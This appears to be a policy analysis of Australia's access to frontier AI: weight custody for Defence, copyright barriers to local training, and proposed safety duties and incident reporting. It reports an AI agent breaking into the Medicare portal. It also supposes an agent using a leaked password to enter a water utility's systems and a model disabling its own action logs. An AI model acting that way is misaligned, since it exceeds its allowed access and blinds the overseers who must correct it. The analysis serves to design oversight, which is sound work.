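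Defence's Chris Crozier was more worried about someone cutting off access on purpose. "We simply can't be working with a technology that's based offshore," he said, where somebody could "have a bad day and turn it off". He wanted the computing power, the application, the data and the decision making to be in Australia. He did not include training, so a model built in California would meet his requirements if Defence had a copy that nobody abroad could disable. Hosting the model on a server in Sydney would not be enough if a company could still shut it down from San Francisco.

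### Four arrangements

ASD now uses the strongest models by sending each request to computers in the United States. It can use a new version as soon as the developer offers it, but the contents of its requests leave Australia.

Under onshore hosting, a developer or cloud company runs the model in an Australian data centre. The service can keep running if its overseas cables are cut, provided that logins and licence checks also work without them. An agency should test this by disconnecting the site for a day. The company can still end the service, and an American company has to obey an American order to do so. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 also lets American authorities, with a warrant or similar order, demand data that American providers control, even if they store it abroad. Encryption protects stored files if the agency keeps the keys, but a model normally has to process requests unencrypted.

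A developer could instead give Australia the model weights to run on a closed network with no outside connection. Nobody abroad could then monitor the model's use or switch it off. The Pentagon had a similar arrangement with Claude, since Anthropic could not access a finished model after delivering it. Continuing to use the model after an American export order might breach the licence or American law, but Defence would still have a working model during any legal dispute. The main drawback is that the model would become outdated unless the developer delivered new versions. The developer would also have to trust Australia to protect the weights, since anyone who stole them could run the model and try to remove its safeguards.

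In onshore training, the company builds the model in Australia. This does not guarantee service to anyone, because the company can copy the finished weights to the United States and run the model only from there. Australia does gain a period, perhaps of months, when the unreleased model is on computers that Australian officials could inspect if the law allowed it.

| Arrangement | Continuity | Secrecy | Updates | Foreign legal reach | Influence over the developer |
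|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model used over a foreign link | Ends if the link fails or someone cuts off access | Requests leave Australia | Immediate, if the developer offers them | Full | That of one customer |
| Foreign model hosted onshore | Can survive a cut cable, but not a decision to end the service | Data can stay in Australia, but the operator may see it | Usually quick | An American operator must obey American orders | Slightly more, through planning approvals and power |
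| Weights held by Australia on a closed network | The existing version keeps running | Strongest | Slow, with a new delivery each time | Covers the licence and later versions, but is hard to enforce on a copy Australia holds | Little, since Australia still needs the next version |
| Model trained onshore | No guarantee | No guarantee | An early look at new models, if the government makes that a condition | American law still binds the company, alongside Australian law | Potentially the most |

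Keeping the weights on a closed network suits Defence best, because a slightly older model that works in a war is more useful to it than a new one that might not. ASD's choice is harder because its staff need the latest model to find flaws before attackers do, but also have secrets to protect. They could use the newest model over the link for less sensitive work and keep an older one on a closed network for secret work and emergencies.

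ASD could set up that fallback without any developer's permission by using an open-weight model, but the two that did well in the British cyber tests are Chinese. A closed network would stop a Chinese model from sending anything to China, but it would not show whether somebody had trained the model to give bad advice on particular subjects. ASD would therefore probably want a weaker model from a friendlier country for anything important.

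### What exists and what is planned

OpenAI's memorandum with NEXTDC, dated 4 December 2025, includes a large cluster of AI chips at NEXTDC's S7 site in Eastern Creek, Sydney. OpenAI (2025) called this "sovereign" infrastructure that would support "sensitive and mission-critical workloads", including the government's. OpenAI said only that it "intends to be an initial offtaker", meaning one of the first customers for the computing capacity, with an option to take more later. In the announcement, it did not offer the government reserved capacity or model weights, or promise to train models at the site. If the project goes ahead as described, Australia will get onshore hosting by an American company, which would help ASD if a cable broke but would not satisfy Crozier.

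Anthropic signed its first Australian data centre deal in September. According to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026), Anthropic will lease part of a $32 billion hub that the Singaporean developer Zerra DC has proposed for Queensland's Western Downs. The local council had not yet approved the hub. Anthropic is expected to run Claude there but not train it unless copyright law changes.

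The closest public match to Crozier's requirements is a cloud from Google. On 19 December 2025, the Australian Department of Defence (2025) announced a multi-year deed with Google Australia for an "air-gapped" cloud, one kept physically apart from outside networks. The department said Australia would retain control of critical Defence assets and that all details would stay confidential. The deed is a standing offer, which normally sets the terms on which a customer may place orders, so the signing does not show how much Defence has bought. It is also not public whether Google's Gemini models run on the system, who holds their weights, or how long the cloud would keep working if Google stopped supplying repairs and updates. The last question matters most for Crozier's purposes, because an air gap stops a supplier from turning the system off remotely, but a system that needs its supplier's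 engineers every month can run independently for only about a month.

Amazon's planned Top Secret cloud will also give the intelligence agencies somewhere to run a model on classified material, but they will still need a developer to supply one on suitable terms. The agencies may already be running models on classified systems without disclosing it.

The government provides ordinary departments with GovAI, a shared AI service for public servants. It added models from several more suppliers in mid-2026, as iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more* reported. The wider choice lets a department switch if one supplier drops out, though Google and Nvidia are both American.

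### Who controls a model that has learned Australian secrets

Australia marks some intelligence AUSTEO, for Australian Eyes Only, to keep it from even its closest allies. The marking works well for documents, but the Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* (2026) argues that it works badly for AI, because training can turn secret information into an ability of the model.

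Defence could fine-tune an American model, which means training it further, on years of AUSTEO intelligence to make it better at recognising an adversary's submarines. The original files would be as easy to classify and secure as before, but their marking would not settle who controls the new ability, because it came from both Australian secrets and an American model. The developer may claim rights in any version of its model, and American law mainly governs the underlying model. Such a case is plausible, since Anthropic's agreement with the US Department of Defense provided for prototypes fine-tuned on American defence data.

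Defence could settle part of this by classifying the fine-tuned weights and keeping them on a closed network. It would need to do so anyway, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and can repeat them. The contract would have to allow Australia to keep and use the fine-tuned version, bar the developer from taking back a copy, and set out what happens when the licence ends.

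Even then, Australia would have to keep up as models are replaced. The Lowy Institute points out that Anthropic retires its models quickly, so Australia could negotiate perfect access today and find within six months that the capability it wanted was in a newer model. Fine-tuning does not carry over from one model to the next, so Defence would have to get the new weights, repeat the training and test the result. The F-35 fighter is a partial precedent. Australia owns its aircraft but depends on continuing software updates, and it set up a laboratory with Britain in the United States to produce the aircraft's mission data. But the F-35 took decades to develop, while AI developers replace their frontier models several times a year.

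Agencies can avoid much of the difficulty by letting the model search classified files as needed instead of fine-tuning it. The secrets then stay in documents that AUSTEO already covers. This approach is simpler to secure and keeps working if the agency changes models. It would probably work well for an analyst who needs to find and compare reports. It would work less well for recognising a submarine from sonar data, a skill that comes from learning from thousands of examples. For that, Defence would have to accept the difficulties of fine-tuning or build a smaller specialised model of its own.

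### Does local training bring "access and influence"?

Ministers had been trying to attract the companies before the hearing. Early in September, Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, travelled to San Francisco and said he wanted Anthropic to find a "second home" in Australia. He cited Australia's political and geological stability, its infrastructure and its membership of the Five Eyes. Cameron Gifford of the Prime Minister's department told the committee that the government hoped for "access and influence" in return. The Rapid Review later supported attracting research and training as well.

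Bradshaw suggested that the government could force companies to give it early access to their newest models so it could test them and propose safety improvements. Gifford expected law enforcement to have "much easier discussions" with companies about misuse that threatened lives. Bradshaw also thought local training would help Australia attract and keep experts, and Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary in the industry department, said it would bring some of the "best and brightest home".

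Wilson's own evidence weakens that last point. She said the Australian AI Safety Institute had already hired Australians from Silicon Valley. No frontier models were being trained in Australia at the time. More people would presumably come for jobs in a developer's laboratory, but a company can put a training cluster in Queensland and leave its researchers in California, since they operate the chips over a network. The easier discussions Gifford mentioned also depend on having people in Australia with authority to act, and a company could open an office for them in Canberra without training anything in the country.

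Early access to new models is the strongest part of the case for hosting training in Australia, but the legal condition would secure that access, and the computers would matter only because they give the company something to lose. The committee soon adopted the idea. On 12 October it wrote to the Prime Minister recommending that companies be required to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Its final report in November also supported conditions on companies that train there, as well as computing capacity reserved for domestic use (summarised in Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*). Reserved capacity would give Australian users chips, but they would still need a model to run on them.

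Australia could try to attach the same condition to selling a model in the country. But it is a small market, so a developer might sell there late or not at all. A developer with billions of dollars in Australian buildings and power connections would find it harder to leave. Britain's testing arrangement was voluntary, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing, which suggests that a binding condition would be worth having.

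The first objection is that the company would still own the model. The government could look at it early and ask for changes, but the developer would decide what the model is for, who else gets it and when to retire it. This would give the government useful access but little influence. Australian testers who found something alarming in a model could do most about it if the law let them delay its release, but such a law would give the company a reason to train somewhere else.

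American law would also apply to the company. If the White House asked a company to withhold a model trained in Queensland from Australian officials, as it did with British testers in September, the company would have to either breach its Australian conditions or defy a government that can stop it from serving foreign customers. Australia would need American agreement to its conditions before it could rely on them, so it would still have to bargain with the United States, as advocates of managed dependence recommend.

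Finally, the company can withdraw its investment or, more easily, fail to renew it. Governments usually gain bargaining power over a foreign-owned mine once it is dug, because the owner cannot move it. But much of the cost of an AI data centre is in chips that go out of date within a few years, and each time the company has to replace them, it can choose another country. By then, local workers and power suppliers will be urging the government to keep the company happy. The government is therefore likely to get its best terms before it grants the approvals and copyright changes the company wants. It should write those terms into a contract or statute then, rather than rely on the company's goodwill later.

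At a Senate committee hearing in October, local technology firms and AI experts said the government should build domestic capability instead of relying solely on American companies to train their models in Australia. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reports that they wanted the government to buy from local companies even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. The firms have an obvious commercial interest, and nobody has shown how Australia could afford a frontier model. But local firms could build the specialised models and closed systems that Defence needs, which would make Defence less dependent on an American company staying in Australia.

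### Why copyright is in the way

Jenna Priestley, an assistant secretary in the Attorney-General's Department, told the September hearing that copyright law was the "key concern" of frontier AI companies. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, reportedly said the company "isn't ready" to talk about training in Australia while the copyright barriers remain.

Training requires a developer to copy enormous amounts of text, images and sound, and copyright owners have the right to control copying. Australian law allows "fair dealing" only for listed purposes, such as study, criticism and news reporting, and commercial AI training does not fit easily under any of them. In the United States, developers rely on the more flexible doctrine of fair use, though copyright owners dispute this in court. Copyright law applies where the copying happens, so copying an Australian novel in Texas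 falls mainly under American law. Australia also protects most foreign works, so a company copying works in Australia could not solve the problem by leaving Australian books out of its training data.

An existing exception in the Copyright Act might matter to security agencies. It lets the Commonwealth, and people it authorises, copy works for government services in return for payment. This could conceivably cover a model built only for ASD, but it is very unlikely to cover a commercial model that the company also sold to other customers.

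In October 2025, the Attorney-General's Department ruled out the companies' preferred solution, a text and data mining exception that would have let developers train on Australian works free and without permission. It began examining a paid collective licence instead. By July 2026, the companies' offer of data centres in return for a copyright carve-out had divided the governing Labor Party, according to *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted to be able to train legally in Australia before its stock exchange listing. Anthony Albanese appeared to settle the matter on 15 July, when he said in a speech that no company should use Australian work to train AI "without the artist's control" (*Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian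 creatives*, AdNews, 2026).

Two months later, Senator David Pocock tabled screenshots of a confidential government consultation paper called "AI on Australian Terms". It set out two options. Under one, a developer that had made deals with enough rights companies could train on any other Australian material that its owners had not protected. Under the other, developers would make deals with collecting societies, which license work on behalf of many creators, and those deals would also cover creators in the same industry who had never joined. Under both, creators who objected would have to "digitally protect" their work. Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called the proposal a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on".

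That description is a little unfair to the proposals, because developers would have to pay somebody, which the exception would not have required. But an opt-out is hard to reconcile with the Prime Minister's promise of control, because a songwriter who has never heard of the scheme would have very little control under it. The News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rights holders' groups wrote to Albanese on 19 October that such arrangements reverse the default so that companies may take content without permission, and that registries and instructions to web crawlers do not work well enough to protect those who object. In a letter of 2 November, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) added that the options could breach Australia's treaty obligations.

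Rights holders also dispute that the law is an obstacle. APRA AMCOS, which licenses music in Australia, says that no major AI platform has asked to license copyright material there in four years. Its chief executive, Dean Ormston, said he wanted training to happen in Australia with proper licences: "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price." This is a strong answer for music, because one body can license a very large catalogue, but a developer could not buy every licence for the open web, which has millions of authors and no body to represent most of them. Frontier training in Australia therefore seems to need some form of collective scheme, and the main dispute is over price and who has to act first.

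Priestley argued that local training would give the government "more control" over how creators are paid, because creators have very limited control or payment when companies train on their work overseas. The committee's final report, tabled on 24 November, recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies training large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that do not comply. Bansal (2026) notes in *AI is learning from creators' work* that the report did not explain how payment would work. If the duty to pay covers only training in Australia, a company can avoid it by keeping its training in the United States, so higher payments make Australia a less attractive place to train.

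Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* counts more than 40 recommendations in the report, none of which is law. Bansal expects draft copyright legislation in early 2027. Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) reports that a former chair of the competition regulator has asked the government to rethink the reforms and warned of a constitutional challenge. A challenge would probably rest on the rule that the Commonwealth must give just terms when it acquires property. Shine Lawyers is investigating a class action over past training, with OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic among the possible defendants. Companies may be reluctant to start copying in Australia until that is resolved.

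Even if Parliament passes a law in 2027, a company would still have to build or equip a site before it could train a model there. Bradshaw told the committee that access to frontier models was "a matter of urgency", and local training would take too long to provide it. Hosting could come sooner, since Anthropic expects it could run Claude in Queensland under current law. Defence and ASD could begin negotiating now to hold a copy of a model's weights on a closed network, although they would need approval from both the developer and the US government.

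## The proposed legal duties for frontier AI companies

In September 2026, the Australian government proposed safety duties only for companies that train models in Australia. The consultation paper, PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), was mostly about the power, water and planning needs of large data centres. But companies training advanced models in Australia would have had to tell federal authorities about "reportable AI incidents", according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). In a note in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026), a reporter was pleasantly surprised that the proposals covered frontier safety at all.

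That note appeared on 18 September, a day before the Prime Minister's office learned that an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal. Officials had therefore thought of compulsory reporting before the incident became a scandal, but their version would not have covered OpenAI, which was not training frontier models in Australia. On 10 November, a month after consultation closed, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese extended the duties to all frontier AI companies operating in the country. White calls the new measures the government's response to the incident, which seems true of their wider scope but not of compulsory reporting itself.

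The duties are still proposals, and no company has to comply with them yet.

### The six duties

Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes what the AI Standards legislation would require of a frontier company:

1. Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment.
2. Identify and manage serious risks from its models.
3. Allow independent evaluation.
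4. Notify the government rapidly when incidents occur.
5. Publish its safety and security frameworks so that others can scrutinise how it governs itself.
6. Adapt as the government updates the standards.

The first duty matters most for cases like the Medicare one because it covers development as well as products on sale. The agent that entered the portal was for internal use, so a law limited to released models would not have covered it.

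It is unclear how much the third duty would require. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing in September, and a duty to "allow" evaluation would prevent the same thing from happening in Australia only if evaluators could insist on getting the model before release. The government has not publicly settled whether they could do so, who they would be, who would pay them, or whether they could test with safeguards off.

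The government defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). This clearly includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it is less clear whether it includes a Chinese laboratory whose open-weight model is a few months behind. Angela Colantuono, who runs the software company SAP in Australia and New Zealand, welcomed the plan but complained that the debate had focused mostly on frontier models, when most organisations would use AI through business software. Albanese had defended a narrow law by saying that Australia might lose the investment altogether if it tried to legislate for every risk.

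A new regulator would enforce the duties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The regulator could impose "significant penalties", but the government has not specified amounts. Ministers are also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models, and criminal penalties for serious breaches of the standards.

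Press accounts of the timetable differ. *Australian PM announces national AI framework, legislation expected in 2027* (Sinha and Maguire, 2026) reported in July that the government planned to introduce legislation early in 2027. CBA Newsroom's *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* (2026) said the standards would pass by early 2027, after talks with state leaders in national cabinet. EconoTimes reported that in November the government set no date for introducing a bill. Introduction in early 2027 is more plausible than passage by then, because no bill is known to have reached Parliament by early December. The duties may also start some time after the law passes, as happened in Europe.

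### The case for compulsion

ASD learns about abnormal AI behaviour largely from the media and voluntary conversations, as Abigail Bradshaw told Parliament in September. It cannot search Australian networks for a misbehaving agent until it knows the agent exists and what it does. News reports usually omit the technical details needed for the search, and developers can choose what to leave out of voluntary conversations.

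The Rapid Review recommends that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents (recommendation 3), and explore ways to support timely reporting (recommendation 4). Albanese's fourth duty goes further than recommendation 3 because it commits the government to compulsory notice, but it sets no time limit.

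The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet argued in the Review that companies have market incentives to develop more capable systems quickly, so regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety. For example, when reporting is voluntary, a developer that admits to a break-in gets bad headlines and a parliamentary hearing, while a rival that keeps quiet about a similar one gets neither. A legal duty to report would remove some of the honest company's disadvantage, which may be one reason a company would want it. Jason Kwon of OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that his company would support a mandatory reporting framework for similar incidents, Xinhua reported.

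Voluntary disclosure did bring both the Medicare intrusion and Anthropic's July incidents to light. It also lets a developer discuss a vague worry with ASD long before it would meet any legal definition of an incident. The law should leave room for those conversations, because a company that talks to the government only when required will send fewer early warnings.

In October the parliamentary committee recommended another approach, which was to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. These experts would not have to wait for the company to decide that an event was reportable. Developers would have reason to object to giving an Australian appointee access to their secrets. The government did not include the idea in its six duties.

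### A hypothetical break-in

Suppose the law is in force in 2028 and an American developer is testing an unreleased agent in California. On Monday, the agent uses a leaked password to enter the maintenance system of a Queensland water utility. It copies a pump maintenance schedule but changes nothing. The developer's monitoring software flags strange traffic at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. By 9 a.m. on Friday, engineers have confirmed what the agent did and which utility it affected.

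| Question | Announced so far | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover the developer? | It covers frontier companies operating in Australia | The technical threshold, and whether selling online from abroad counts as operating |
| Is the break-in reportable? | Companies must report incidents | What an incident is, and whether failed attempts and internal tests count |
| When is the report due? | Rapidly | The time limit, and whether it runs from the first alert or from confirmation |
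| Who receives it? | The government | Which agency, and whether the developer must also tell the utility |
| What must the report contain? | No detail | Whether the developer must hand over the agent's records and correct early mistakes |
| Who else may see it? | No detail | Whether Australia can pass it to foreign partners or use it to prosecute the developer |
| Can anyone halt the agent? | No detail | Whether the regulator can order a developer to stop a test |

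Under a 72-hour limit, the report would be due at 9 a.m. on Saturday if the clock started with Wednesday's alert, or at 9 a.m. on Monday if it started with Friday's confirmation. The earlier deadline seems better, provided that the law accepts an incomplete first report. The law should also require corrections, since OpenAI gave a mistaken assurance about credentials.

If the monitoring missed the agent and the developer found the break-in two months later, both deadlines would start two months late, much as they would have in the Medicare case. The regulator would therefore have to use the duty to maintain security controls to insist on adequate monitoring.

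Who receives the report matters almost as much. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents within 12 hours of becoming aware of them, and less serious ones within 72 hours. But the water utility in this example does not know about the incident. If the developer reports only to a new AI regulator, the utility may keep using the leaked password over the weekend. OpenAI made the opposite mistake in September when it wrote only to the affected agency, and the rest of the government found out later. The simplest solution would be a single report sent to the regulator and ASD at the same time, with a separate duty to warn the victim.

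The hardest question may be whether companies must report near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm but did not. Under that definition, the OpenAI agent's failed attempt to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare would probably be reportable. But agents make many odd requests, and a regulator that received reports of them all would soon stop reading them. One compromise would be to require companies to report successful intrusions immediately and summarise failed ones monthly.

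If the same agent had also targeted a utility in New Zealand, ASD would want to tell its counterpart there straight away. The developer might object that the report contained trade secrets. The Cyber Security Act 2024 already restricts what the government may do with information that victims volunteer, and Parliament could write similar rules for developers' reports. Those rules would need to let the government share technical details quickly with partner agencies, or Australia would be withholding the kind of warning it wants from others.

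### How Europe and California do it

The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already require reports from some of the same companies.

| | Australian proposal | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Not yet law | European Commission able to enforce since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | "Rapidly" | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
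| Evaluation | Companies must allow independent evaluation | Companies must evaluate the riskiest models; the code generally expects outside evaluators, and the Commission can run its own tests | Large developers must publish how far they used outside evaluators |
| Maximum fine | Not announced | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | US$1 million per violation |

A company with annual revenue of US$20 billion could be fined up to US$600 million under the European rules, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. A large developer could treat a Californian fine as a minor expense.

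The European code gives companies that sign it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cyber security breach. If a five-day limit had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 17 August, 24 days sooner than it did. Under California's ordinary limit, it would have heard 14 days sooner.

Neither law would probably have required a report of the Medicare intrusion, even if it had happened where that law applied. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk. Under the European code, OpenAI could have argued that the intrusion was not serious because it took mainly statistics. If Australia copies either definition, its new law may not cover the kind of incident that led the government to extend it. The Review's phrase "misaligned behaviour" is a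 better starting point because it describes what the model did rather than how much damage followed.

Britain has no comparable duty. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting and statutory powers to access models among the gaps in British regulation. It also lists a "power to stop", which is missing from accounts of the Australian plan too.

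### Can Australia enforce it?

The companies, their records and most of their staff are in the United States. An Australian regulator could fine a local subsidiary or, if the law allowed it, restrict sales. A developer that found the duties too heavy could delay releasing its models in Australia or leave the market, and Merchant's account of Australia's dependence on American models suggests that Australia would suffer more than the developer. The government replies that clear rules will build trust and attract investment. OpenAI, at least, has promised to support reporting, and companies that want Australian data centres have reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

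This reply is fairly convincing for the large American developers. They already report to the EU and California, so one more report would hardly drive them out. It is much less convincing for a foreign laboratory that releases its model weights publicly and has no office, customers or assets in Australia, because such a company may never pay a fine.

Undetected incidents are a bigger problem than unpaid fines. A company that hides an incident is punished only if somebody finds out. If one in ten hidden incidents came to light, a A$50 million penalty would have an expected cost of A$5 million, and a company might prefer that to the publicity of reporting the incident. To detect more of them, Australia needs other sources of information, such as foreign regulators, its own network monitoring and employees who can speak up without losing their jobs. The British committee also lists whistleblower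 protection as a gap.

Existing infrastructure law cannot replace the proposed duties. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* says the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers AI infrastructure only when it serves government or other critical infrastructure, and argues for extending the Act to all AI infrastructure. That would bring more Australian data centres under the Act, but the extended Act would not have applied to an agent running on computers in America.

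### Penalties and candour

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion because it chose to search billions of old runs. If each discovery could lead to a prosecution, its lawyers might advise a shorter search. They would also want to approve the first report, making it slower and vaguer. The proposed criminal offence makes this concern more serious. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the Medicare case had exposed a gap in criminal liability, and that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

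Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney expects civil penalties to be "much more useful". He compares the plan with workplace safety law, where unreasonable conduct brings a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can bring a criminal charge. Michael Duffy of Monash University supports both kinds of liability but expects it to be hard to prove fault and to show that a harm was foreseeable. A prosecutor would need the company's own records to prove these things, and the company would know this when deciding what to record.

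The Review calls for collaboration and accountability to "work together", and the government could use recommendation 4 to set out how. The law could punish a company for failing to report or to monitor its agents, but limit the use of a promptly made report as evidence against the company that made it. A company that searched its records and reported what it found would then face less legal risk than one that did not look. The reporting company would still be liable for reckless conduct that investigators proved from other evidence.

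In Australian aviation, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigates accidents without assigning blame, while the Civil Aviation Safety Authority enforces the rules. AI oversight could be divided the same way, with the AI Safety Institute studying incidents and the new regulator deciding on penalties. As described, the Institute would work with the regulator on technical oversight, so developers will want to know early whether information they give to one will be shared with the other.

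### Duplicated reports

A developer whose agent broke into systems in several countries could have to report to authorities in the European Union, California and Australia, each with its own definitions and deadline. If the agent used a model that an Australian bank had bought, the bank might also have to report under privacy and infrastructure law. Engineers would spend part of the first few days writing reports instead of tracing the agent.

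The September consultation paper promised a simple and consistent approach and said the standards would complement state planning processes, but this does little about reports to foreign regulators. The common international standards mentioned in the Review's terms of reference would help more. Until they exist, the government could accept a copy of a European or Californian report as the first notice and ask for only the Australian details later. It would lose little by doing so if Australia kept its own shorter deadline and broader definition for incidents on Australian systems.

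Some overlap is useful. Good Ancestors' *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026), an April submission on infrastructure law, supported reforms that would make it easier for ministers to issue directions in response to security threats, including those from AI. Ministers need to know about an incident to give sensible directions about it, so the AI regulator's reports would need to reach the officials who advise on those powers.

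### Security agencies' own uses

As described, the duties apply to companies that develop frontier models, not to ASD or Defence as users. It is undecided whether a developer would have to report an incident that happened while it was supplying either of them. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Australian agencies will probably ask for a similar exclusion.

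A complete exemption would allow some model faults to go unreported. Suppose a model on one of ASD's closed networks starts disabling the logs that record its actions. The developer cannot see the network, so it would have nothing to report. ASD would know, but the proposed duties would not require it to tell anyone, and hospitals and banks may be running the same model with the same fault. ASD could give the developer a description of the behaviour with the classified details removed, and report the full case to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security.

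American secrecy rules may forbid a developer to tell an Australian regulator about a fault it discovers during classified work for the Pentagon, even if Australian law requires disclosure. Only an agreement between the two governments could resolve the conflict.

Even a broad reporting duty might not cover the discovery that prompted the December cryptography warning. The models that found the weaknesses had worked as their developers intended, so nobody would naturally call it an incident. The discovery would fit better under the duty to identify and manage serious risks, but accounts of that duty do not mention reporting findings to the government. If ASD wants to hear about such discoveries directly from developers, the bill will have to include a separate requirement.
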